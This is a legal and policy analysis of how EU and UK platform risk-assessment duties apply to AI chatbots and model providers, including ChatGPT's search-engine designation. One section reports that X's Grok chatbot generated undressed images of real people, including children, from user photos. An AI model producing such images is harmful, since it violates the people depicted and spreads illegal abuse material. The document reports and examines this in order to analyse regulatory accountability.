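# Applying platform risk-assessment duties to general-purpose AI model providers

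## What do platform risk-assessment duties require?

Platform risk-assessment duties legally require companies that run online services to assess how their services could cause harm and to act on the harms they find. Two laws have brought such duties into wide use. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets rules for online intermediaries but requires only the very largest to assess risks. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, or OSA, requires risk assessments from a much wider range of services and leaves enforcement to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Legislators had in mind social networks, video sites and search engines, where other people supply the content and the company stores, ranks and distributes it.

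Companies that develop general-purpose AI models differ from hosts because their systems produce the text or images. Whether duties designed for hosts can work for these companies depends largely on procedural rules about what counts as a service, which harms the company must look for, and when the assessment is due.

### From model to service

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products ("foundation model" means much the same). It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training on huge amounts of data. To make the model usable, someone has to run it on a computer and add software, such as standing instructions on how to behave, filters that block some requests, and a window to type in. The model and that software together are an AI system. A company that offers the system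 to people over the internet, with accounts and terms of use, is running a service. ChatGPT, for example, is a service that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

A model provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available, whether or not it also runs a chatbot. Its model can reach people in several ways. If the provider runs its own chatbot, it controls everything from the training data to the complaints form. It may also sell access to another company, a downstream provider, which sends its customers' questions to the model provider's computers and shows the replies in its own product, such as a homework helper or a shop's help desk. The model provider still processes every request and can cut off the downstream provider, but it may know very little about who is asking. The model provider may also publish the model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models.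 It then cannot see how people use the downloaded model, and anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out of it.

The duties in the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act apply to services, while the EU's AI Act has a separate duty that applies to the most capable models themselves. How far the two platform laws cover a chatbot depends on its features. A standalone chatbot, which answers from its own model without searching the live web or letting users share its output on the service, is hard to classify under these laws.

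### The DSA cycle

Under EU law, a hosting service stores information that its users supply, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public at the users' request. Both are exempt from liability for what users store if they do not know that the content is illegal, or if they act quickly once they know. The risk-assessment duty does not change this exemption. It concerns how the company designs and runs the service, so a platform can breach the duty without being liable for any individual post.

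The cycle begins when the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with an average of 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, a threshold set to represent 10% of the EU's population. Companies report their own user numbers, but the Commission may rely on other information if they don't. The heaviest duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company and end if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023.

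Clipfield is a fictional video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU and several million in the UK, many of them teenagers. People upload recorded clips, comment on them and send each other direct messages. The company now wants to add live streaming.

As a designated service, Clipfield must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do this once a year, and also before deploying any functionality "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". Article 34 gives no test for "critical", so the company makes the first judgement. Clipfield would struggle to argue that live broadcasting isn't critical, because its moderators check recordings, and a live broadcast reaches its audience before anyone can check it.

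"Systemic risk" has no definition in the DSA either. In that law it means, roughly, a society-wide risk from a very large service. (The AI Act uses the same words for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.) In place of a definition, Article 34(1) lists four groups of risk that every assessment must include:

- The spread of illegal content. For Clipfield that would include live footage of an attack or of child abuse.
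- Negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. A streamer films passers-by who never agreed to it; a nervous moderator cuts off a lawful protest.
- Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, such as a broadcast from outside a polling station that falsely tells people it has closed.
- Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Teenagers who stay up streaming for paid gifts belong here.

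For the last three groups, the company must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", including harm that has not happened yet and harm caused by legal conduct.

Article 34(2) then requires a company to examine, as possible causes, its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", its content moderation, its terms and how it enforces them, its advertising systems and its use of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, how fast material can spread, and regional and linguistic differences. Clipfield, for example, would check whether its recommender will promote live video more than recorded video because people watch it for longer, and whether moderators who understand Hungarian are on duty at night. The company must weigh severity and probability and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

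The company must then mitigate the risks it has identified, by making the harm less likely or less severe. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", with particular attention to their effects on fundamental rights. It lists eleven kinds of measure that a company may use, from changing the design of the service to age verification. One is prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass for real. The company chooses which measures to use. Clipfield, for example, might put a thirty-second delay on streams, restrict streaming to accounts older than three months, or bar under-16s from broadcasting. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can order a company to assess and address its contribution to the threat, but the company still chooses the specific measures.

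Outsiders check a company's work in two ways. Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who has sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months can't do the audit. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. Under Article 40, researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure may apply for vetted researcher status from the national regulator in the company's home country. The regulator can then require the company to give them data to study systemic risks. The company may ask for changes to the request only if it does not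 have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Under Article 42, companies report their assessments to the European Commission before they publish them. The Commission expects to receive each assessment as soon as the company completes it, including the special assessments that precede a launch. The company then has until three months after it receives the audit report to publish the results, and it may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages. The duties took effect for the first designated services in August 2023. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's brief *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* dates the first public reports to late 2024 and judges that they fell far short of their potential. Clipfield's live-streaming feature may have been running for a year before the public can read about its assessment.

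Under Article 74 of the DSA, a company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The DSA also requires the company to have a head of compliance who reports directly to top management and cannot be removed without its approval. This person must ensure that staff identify risks and that the company mitigates them.

### The OSA's two assessments

The British duty applies regardless of a service's size. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one where content from one user "may be encountered by another user, or other users, of the service", which covers a village forum as well as Clipfield. Search services are in scope too. Woodhouse (2026) notes in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that a service must also have links with the UK. The illegal-content duties have been in force since March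 2025. Ofcom is phasing in the rest of the Act, with full implementation expected in mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026).

Every provider of a service in scope must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" illegal content risk assessment. Under section 9, the provider must examine its user base, the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and the risk that someone will use the service to commit or facilitate a crime. It must also examine how the service's functionalities, algorithms and business model affect these risks. Illegal content is content that amounts to certain kinds of criminal offence, and on a user-to-user service the term covers only content that users generate, upload or share. Parliament singled out more than 130 "priority offences" for special attention. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) groups them into 18 kinds, including terrorism, child sexual abuse,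 fraud, foreign interference and encouraging suicide.

A service that children are likely to use needs a second assessment, which also covers lawful material. The Act divides that material into three categories. The first is pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which the company must prevent children of any age from encountering. The second includes bullying, incitement to hatred, serious violence and dangerous stunts. The third is anything else that presents a "material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children", and the company must notify Ofcom if it finds any. The company has to consider different age groups separately.

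Ofcom has produced several documents to support these sections. Its Register of Risks collects evidence on how each kind of harm arises online. In 2026, according to Ofcom's *New priority offences*, it added research on AI chatbots to the chapter on suicide and self-harm. Ofcom uses the Register to produce Risk Profiles, which are checklists linking features of a service to the harms they tend to bring. Every company must take account of these profiles. Codes of practice then recommend measures. Ofcom also recommends, but does not require, a four-step method for using these documents together.

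Clipfield's live streaming shows how the steps run:

1. The company identifies the kinds of illegal content it must assess and goes through the Risk Profile. Live streaming has its own entry there, which links it to terrorism, grooming, child abuse imagery, animal cruelty, suicide and self-harm, hate and harassment, in part because moderating in real time is hard.
2. It judges the likelihood and impact of each kind of harm and assigns a level: negligible, low, medium or high. Ofcom provides tables for this. For child abuse imagery, a video service with several of the listed risk factors should normally rate itself at least medium, and Clipfield now has child users, direct messaging and live streaming.
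3. It looks up which measures the codes recommend for a service of its size, features and risk levels, decides what to do, does it and writes everything down.
4. It reports the result to its own senior management, monitors whether the measures work, and reviews the assessment, at least every twelve months if it follows Ofcom's advice.

The second step depends on evidence, and Ofcom says the assessment "should not be a theoretical exercise". All companies must look at core evidence such as user complaints, data on who their users are, and past incidents. Large or risky services should add evidence such as product tests or the views of outside experts. For an AI company, the natural counterpart to a product test is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful results. Much of the core evidence is a record of what has already gone wrong on the service, so it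 is more useful for assessing Clipfield's recorded clips than a feature nobody has used yet.

Because Clipfield has many teenage users, it must repeat the process for the children's assessment. Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* also sets out four steps, and the company must keep a separate record of each assessment.

Providers must complete the risk assessment before launch. Section 9(4) requires a new one before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", and section 11 sets the same rule for children's risk assessments. Ofcom gives adding live streaming as an example of a significant change. It says that putting a new machine-learning model inside an existing recommender system can also count, as can changing what the recommender is designed to maximise. The same change is more likely to be significant on a large service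 than on a small one.

The rules are more lenient for a brand-new service. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) allows three months after launch for the first assessment. If Clipfield released live streaming as a genuinely separate app, it could launch the app first and assess the risks afterwards.

The UK's publication duty is narrower than the EU's. Only services in the categories with the heaviest duties, Category 1 for user-to-user services and 2A for search, must publish a summary of their findings and send Ofcom the full record. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) reports that Ofcom issued the register naming these services in July 2026. Ofcom also asks for the records of other services it supervises closely. According to the law firm Wiggin, it expects companies that use their own risk headings to map them onto the official ones. Ofcom can fine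 a company that fails to carry out a proper assessment up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Where the two laws part

The most obvious difference is coverage. If Clipfield had 4 million EU users instead of 60 million, Article 34 would not apply to it. Its British duties would not change, though Ofcom might expect less elaborate evidence and fewer measures.

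The laws also treat lawful content seen by adults differently. Under the DSA, platforms must assess the risk of lawful falsehoods damaging an election; *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key systemic risks. The British assessment covers psychological or physical harm to individuals and, for adults, only harm from illegal content and criminal use of the service. A false claim about polling stations is covered only if it amounts to an offence, for example as part of a foreign interference campaign. Category 1 services have a separate duty to assess certain lawful content and offer adults tools to control what they see, but this duty does not make them answerable for their effect on public debate.

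The EU and UK also differ in who chooses the measures. In the EU, the company chooses them and then defends its choice to an auditor and to the Commission. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found little uniformity across the first assessments and attributed this to the absence of formal guidance from the Commission. In the UK, the regulator chooses many of the measures and sets them out in codes. A UK Government memorandum to Parliament explains that the codes are optional, but that a company that adopts every relevant measure in them "will be treated as having complied with the corresponding duties". This safe harbour covers the duty to protect users but not the duty to assess risk, so Clipfield would still have to do its own assessment even if it adopted every relevant measure.

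A code can only recommend what the regulator has already studied, and that can take a long time even for a familiar feature with a long record of misuse, such as live streaming. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed measures to protect children on livestreams in June 2025. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026), research to support the codes, followed in September 2026. Ofcom's *Online Safety* statement, with its decisions on the outstanding proposals, came out that November, about seventeen months after the proposal. The EU's approach does not require the regulator to study a new risk first, but it relies on the company to recognise the risk and be candid about it.

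## When does EU platform law already cover an AI chatbot?

The DSA has no category for chatbots, but a chatbot can come under the law's heaviest duties in two ways. The Commission can designate the chatbot itself, as it did with OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026. A company can also build a chatbot into a platform that the Commission has already designated, as with Grok on the social network X. The platform's risk assessment must then cover the chatbot. Neither way is well tested, since OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and the Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026.

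### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The DSA requires search engines to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT search, which answers questions using live web pages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 and about 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the 45 million threshold. By October 2025 the figure was 120.4 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said then that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, could fall under the DSA, but only on a "case-by-case basis", as quoted by GDN Online.

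The Commission then took about ten months to decide. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on a reported 159.1 million monthly EU users. Search Engine Journal traced that number to OpenAI's disclosure for the six months ending in March. Before the designation, the category included only Google Search, with 364 million declared users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI must comply with the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk within four months, by January 2027, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI said it was preparing to do so, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

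All of these figures count only people who used search, not those who only chat with ChatGPT or use it to draft letters or write code. The same is true of the newer figure in OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which puts ChatGPT search at 185.6 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2026.

The legal basis is Article 3(j) of the DSA, which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full. It defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and that "returns results in any format" in which they can find information related to the request. The Commission's brief public explanation is that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Two days after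 the announcement, the media-law researcher Mast (2026) pointed out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not published the decision itself, so the first commentators had little more than that explanation to interpret.

The other available label was "online platform", which Reddit and Roblox received on the same day. That label depends on spreading users' material to the public, and most conversations with ChatGPT are private. There is still some case for the platform label. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, because it performs searches but also stores what users type and the customised versions of ChatGPT they build. They think OpenAI should have to assess the risks from both sides of the product. The Commission adopted the word "hybrid" but applied only the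 search label.

### Can a service that writes its answers be a search engine?

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a particular blood-pressure drug. A traditional search engine returns ten links, and the people who wrote those pages are responsible for what is on them. ChatGPT may read several of the same pages and write one paragraph of advice, which can contain a mistake that is in none of them.

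Critics of the designation think this difference is too large to ignore. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that the DSA covers only intermediary services and assumes that an intermediary stays essentially neutral towards content that other people produce. Most of what a chatbot returns appears to be its own output. Bassini sees a fine line between compiling other people's material and something closer to editing, and doubts that legislators in 2022 had generative AI in mind when they drew up the categories. Another legal scholar, Joan Barata, told Tech Policy Press before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Barata would separate tools that only help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers, "even if originally based on search".

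Supporters rely mainly on the phrase "in any format" in the definition. It does not require a list of links, so a written summary of web pages can count as a result. Mast finds the Commission's reading defensible for this reason, and adds that many people already use chatbots as search engines. Chatbots fit the DSA even less well than search engines, which Mast observes were an awkward fit from the start because legislators designed the law around services that host and spread other people's content.

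Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi made a broader argument for the designation six months before it happened, in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They wanted the Commission to interpret the definition by function, so that the form of the answer wouldn't matter if people use a service to find information from across the web. They cited the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, which took a "functional approach" to deciding who counted as the provider of a service. The decision is decent evidence of how the Commission prefers to read the DSA, but weaker evidence of how a court would read Article 3(j), which concerns a different term. The three writers acknowledged that no court had yet applied the article to generative AI.

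Past practice also supports the Commission's position. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, and so has OpenAI in its transparency reports. OpenAI had therefore already accepted the search-engine label for ChatGPT's search feature when the label carried only light duties. Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, now also writes answers, called AI Overviews. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's access rights for researchers to study whether these answers take readers away from news sites. If a written answer could never be a search result, the DSA would no longer cover this part of Google Search either.

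But "in any format" describes only the form a search result can take. It does little to show that a company that writes the answer is still an intermediary, and it doesn't make an answer that ChatGPT wrote from training alone a search result. The designation therefore looks solid for ChatGPT's search answers but is harder to defend for everything else the product does.

A court ruling may be some way off, since OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply. Amazon did challenge the designation of its online marketplace, and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) announced the dismissal in November 2025.

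### Does OpenAI have to assess chat without search?

The Commission counted the users of ChatGPT search and then designated "ChatGPT". Bassini considers it an open question whether the duties cover only the search features or the whole service. If they cover only search, OpenAI has to assess the risks when someone asks where to vote on Sunday and ChatGPT looks it up. It does not have to assess the risks when a sixteen-year-old talks for two hours about wanting to die and ChatGPT never consults the web, or when someone uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a humiliating version of it.

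One possible answer, based on earlier designations, is that the law covers only part of the app. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, which combines private messaging with public posts. The Commission designated it for its social networking component and not for its messaging service. In January 2026 it similarly designated WhatsApp on the basis of the 51.7 million people who use Channels, the feature for broadcasting to followers. By analogy, ChatGPT's designation for search would not cover its chat function, as Snapchat's does not cover private messages.

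The analogy with Snapchat is weaker than it looks. Snapchat's messages and public posts are different activities, and the company could study one without learning much about the other. By contrast, Vermeulen and Lemoine describe ChatGPT's search as "fully integrated into the product". The same model replies in the same window whether or not it has searched the web, and it may search for one message but not the next. OpenAI probably couldn't assess its search answers properly without also examining how the model behaves when it isn't searching.

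The chat function may also be covered under Article 34(1), which requires the assessment to include the designated service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a related system of ChatGPT's search. The DSA doesn't define "related systems". Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, reads the term broadly because recital 84, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, tells companies to look at "all the algorithmic systems that may be relevant". But the recital's examples are recommender and advertising systems, which help a service deliver its main function. Chat does not obviously help search in this way, and if anything, search helps chat.

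Vermeulen and Lemoine have a fallback argument that avoids this problem. Even if chat is not a related system, they argue, the model selects, ranks and cites the sources in every search answer, so its training data and design belong in the assessment. This seems the safest of the arguments, but it is also the narrowest, because it covers the model only so far as it affects what people find through search. OpenAI would have to examine whether ChatGPT favours certain newspapers, but might not have to examine the sixteen-year-old's conversation at all.

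That conversation is the kind of case many people hope the designation will cover. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require protections for users' mental well-being inside the app, including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk. Such protections would help few people if they applied only when ChatGPT searched the web. The Commission's notice mentions physical and mental well-being, but only as part of the standard list for every designated service, so the mention is weak evidence about scope. According to PPC Land, designation also gives the Commission power to investigate the functionalities behind a service and, where applicable, "any related system". The Commission can therefore ask OpenAI about chat before deciding whether chat is covered.

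Even the undisputed part of the assessment will be unfamiliar work. OpenAI will have to assess its advertising system, because it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026. It will also have to consider media pluralism, which Article 34 lists among the fundamental rights at risk, because fewer people may visit a newspaper's website if ChatGPT summarises its reporting. Mast expects the methods to differ from those for ordinary platforms, because developers already test their chatbots in laboratory conditions. He thinks the assessment should also look at how people in the EU use the service in practice.

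Deciding when to reassess risks may be the hardest part. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and new features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess it. The duty to reassess before a critical launch suits a single, recognisable change like Clipfield's live streaming. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the screen may look the same while the answers change on every subject, from medicine to elections. Article 34 refers to deploying "functionalities", but the text does not make clear whether a new model counts as one.

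### Grok inside X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the company that bought X in March 2025. It has its own website and app, and it is also part of X, which the Commission had designated as a very large platform. X users can talk to Grok privately and post what it generates. They can also tag the @grok account under someone else's post, and Grok replies publicly.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users discovered that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it remove the clothes. Women and children were the main targets. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. The article cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Many more images showed adults who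 had not consented.

X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This response treats the user as the author and the company as a host that enforces the rules. That view fits badly when the company's own software generated the image and its own account published it. As criticism grew, the company admitted to "lapses in safeguards". By 14 January 2026, according to Yaşar, it had announced changes to stop the @grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, but no changes to the chatbot's other versions or to the model.

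On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok under the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), X may not have properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being. X also may not have carried out a special assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying features with a critical impact on its risks. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists the articles involved as 34 (assessment), 35 (mitigation) and 42 (reporting). The Commission also extended its investigation into X's recommender systems, open since December 2023. In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation.

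The charge about the missing report is in some ways simpler than the one about X's safeguards, which requires the Commission to judge what was reasonable and proportionate. For the missing report, the Commission mostly has to check whether and when X wrote an assessment of Grok, though X could still argue that Grok's features were not "critical" and needed no special report.

Vergnolle reviewed the three annual risk reports that X had published and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. In one of them, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". If X had seriously assessed an image generator before launch, the next annual report would probably mention it, though the published reports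 don't rule out that X sent the Commission a separate report on Grok.

X might answer that Grok is a different service from a different company, and that the Commission has never designated it. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and, after examining its legal and technical links to X, concludes that it is either part of X's own service or a related system. Yaşar had reached a similar view, somewhat more cautiously, before the proceedings began. Users open Grok from a tab inside X and can post its images directly, and when xAI bought X, Elon Musk announced that the companies were combining their data, models and distribution. The argument for coverage is stronger for Grok than for ChatGPT's chat function, because Grok's output goes straight onto the designated platform and creates the risk that X has to assess.

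If Grok is a related system, X must do more than delete images once they appear. Yaşar argues that X's risk assessment would have to cover how the chatbot works, including the model that generates the images, and that X would need safeguards for both the chatbot and the model. These could include a filter that blocks requests to undress anyone in a photograph, or retraining the model. Article 35 already lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems among the possible measures. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. An honest assessment would have had to explain why a team of that size was enough.

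Yaşar also warns that the DSA was written with other people's content in mind, and that content a platform generates for itself "does not sit comfortably within this framework". This doubt matters less for the Grok images because they spread on X, and spreading illegal content is the first item on Article 34's list, whoever made the content. It matters more for an image that someone makes in Grok's separate app and sends to classmates through a messaging service. X plays no part in that, and the Commission's notice refers only to Grok's functionalities within X.

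On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the proceedings as still unfinished, more than ten months after they opened. That isn't unusually slow. The DSA sets no deadline for concluding a case. By PPC Land's dates, the Commission took about nineteen months from opening proceedings against the shopping platform Temu to fining it €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in the late summer of 2027. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should use the decision to establish that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their risk assessments at will. If the Commission cannot enforce the law over child abuse images, where illegality is least in doubt, she sees little hope for harder subjects such as disinformation.

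### Services and models outside the heaviest duties

Most chatbots have too few EU users to owe a systemic-risk assessment. ChatGPT search had 41.3 million in early 2025, below the 45 million threshold, and smaller rivals today do not owe an assessment either. Mast expects other chatbots with comparable search functions to follow ChatGPT once they pass the threshold. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, likewise concludes that coverage depends on what a service does, whatever its owner calls it. Because OpenAI counts only search users, a chatbot that searches the web by default will reach 45 million much sooner than one in which people have to switch search on.

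A chatbot that never searches the web may fall outside the risk-assessment duties, however many users it has. Without a search function, it doesn't meet the definition of an online search engine in Article 3(j), and if users can't share its output with the public on the service, it doesn't meet the definition of an online platform either. A companion app designed for long, emotional conversations could have 100 million users in the EU and still not have to do a risk assessment under Article 34. This follows from the wording of the definitions, but the Commission might read them more broadly, as its critics think it did with ChatGPT.

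Developers that only sell their models to other companies seem to be further out still. The Commission designates services with users, and such a developer offers the public neither a search engine nor a platform. The same goes for one that publishes its model's weights for download. Nor does OpenAI's designation obviously extend to its business customers. If a homework helper with three million users runs on the same model as ChatGPT, the designation covers ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI nor the homework company has to assess under the DSA what the model tells those pupils. (The AI Act has a separate duty for developers of the most capable models.)

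When the customer is a designated platform, the customer must assess the risks. If Clipfield added a chatbot licensed from an outside developer, Clipfield would have to assess it, much as X should have assessed Grok. But X and Grok had the same owner, so the people responsible for the platform could in principle demand changes to the model. Clipfield would be assessing a model it had not trained and might not be allowed to inspect, and Article 34 would not oblige the developer to help.

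## What did regulators first tell generative AI providers?

In 2024, nearly two years before the Commission opened its case over Grok, regulators began to explain how platform law applied to generative AI. The early documents from the Commission and Ofcom created no new duties. They applied existing ones to products that generate text or images, and mostly addressed companies that already ran a platform or a search engine.

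### The Commission's questions to eight services

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent questions about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked what they were doing about hallucinations (false information that an AI system presents as fact), deepfakes that spread quickly, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. According to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*, the services had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April for the rest. The Commission also asked for internal documents and risk assessments on more subjects, including illegal content, gender-based violence, the protection of minors and mental well-being.

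The questions covered "both the dissemination and the creation of generative AI content". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* links them to Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. So by early 2024 the Commission believed that a designated service was responsible for what its own AI tools produced as well as what its users posted.

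None of the eight had to reply. The Commission can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by formal decision, which it must answer. A company that replies voluntarily can still be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

Microsoft's answer about Bing did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May it sent a binding request for internal documents and data that Bing had not disclosed about two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. The Commission suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over risks to public debate and elections (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Microsoft had ten days to reply. If it missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company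 had been "fully cooperating" with a voluntary request. The German news agency dpa found the Commission's announcement contradictory about whether Microsoft had replied badly or not at all (*EU Commission gives Microsoft 10 days to hand over Bing AI documents*).

It is unclear whether the request led to anything further. Less than five months later, on 1 October 2024, Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate consumer service, according to Bing's transparency report for the second half of that year (Microsoft (2025)). The report does not link the launch to the Commission's questions, and Microsoft had obvious commercial reasons for it. But the Commission had designated only Bing, so the conversational product it had asked about was no longer part of a designated service. Bing kept an AI search feature and continued to report on it. A company can apparently change which duties apply to a chatbot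 by reorganising its products.

X also received an early warning when the European Commission asked it on 8 May 2024 for information about its risk assessment for introducing generative AI tools in the EU. About twenty months later, the Commission opened proceedings over whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks.

### Measures for elections

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April 2024, six weeks before the European Parliament elections. They are meant for designated platforms and search engines whose services pose risks to elections, and the Commission suggests that smaller services treat them as "a source of inspiration". The measures are recommendations, but the duty to mitigate election risks is binding, so a designated service that ignores a recommended measure should address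 the risk in another way.

The Commission separates services people can use to create deceptive AI content from those they can use to spread it. For the second group, the measures are mostly familiar from content moderation: labeling deepfakes, keeping the label on when someone shares the image, working with fact-checkers, letting advertisers declare AI-generated material, and detecting the watermarks that generators leave in their output.

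The measures for services that create content are more unusual. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether she can still vote by post after moving house. The Commission recommends that the provider:

- base the answer as far as possible on official sources, quote them accurately, and show the voter where the information came from;
- warn her that the answer may be wrong and suggest that she check it with an authoritative source;
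- carry out and document red-teaming focused on elections before releasing the system, with outside experts as well as its own staff, and then release it in stages;
- set measures of safety and factual accuracy for answers about elections, monitor them continually, and act when they slip;
- filter out requests that break its rules on elections, and make AI-generated images, audio and video detectable.

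Red-teaming before release and a staged launch are steps an AI developer takes, with no obvious equivalent for a platform that hosts other people's posts. This list is therefore the closest the early guidance comes to instructions for model providers, although it concerns only elections and applies only "to the extent this is technically feasible". The Commission intended the guidelines to remain relevant after June 2024, and they have also been addressed to OpenAI since the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026.

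The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued that the guidelines should not push platforms in general towards particular methods such as watermarking. It wanted the Commission to name basic failures that would count as negligence, such as having nobody who knows the country or its language. This argument has some merit, because a watermark may help people recognise a fake video of a candidate but does not help a voter who was given the wrong deadline for postal voting. Still, without a list of methods, a provider would have even less idea of what the Commission expected from a chatbot, which was a new kind of product for the DSA in 2024.

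The guidelines' advice for after the election fits chatbots less well. The Commission recommends that each service review how its measures worked, with figures on how quickly it responded to posts that users flagged, how many people saw the content it acted on, and how many violations of its election policies it found. These figures are designed for a feed, and a chatbot provider could report all of them without reporting how many voters received a wrong answer. The review should also cover whether the service met its internal targets. This would include accuracy if the provider had set a target for it, but the Commission leaves the choice of targets to the provider.

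### Chatbots on platforms that children use

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), issued in July, cover many more companies. They deal with protecting minors and apply to every online platform accessible to minors, whatever its number of users, except those run by small firms. They would not cover a standalone chatbot, because an online platform has to spread users' information to the public. They also do not obviously cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine, though OpenAI must consider minors in its systemic-risk assessment.

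If Clipfield added a chatbot to help teenagers with their homework, the Commission would expect it to assess the risks to minors first. The chatbot should not turn on automatically, appear among a teenager's suggested contacts or be grouped with their friends. A warning in child-friendly language should stay visible for the whole conversation and explain that the chatbot differs from a human and can be wrong. Teenagers and their parents should be able to opt out, and the chatbot must not steer anyone towards a purchase. Clipfield should also have filters to stop it producing material harmful to minors.

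Clipfield would have to repeat its review of risks to minors at least once a year and after any significant change to the platform's design. The Commission gives "integration of generative AI tools" as an example of such a change. It also tells platforms to follow the precautionary principle, which means that if there is a reasonable indication that a feature poses risks to children, the company should act on it until there is evidence that the feature is not harmful. This could be demanding for an AI companion, because Clipfield could not wait for research to establish that long emotional conversations with software are harmful.

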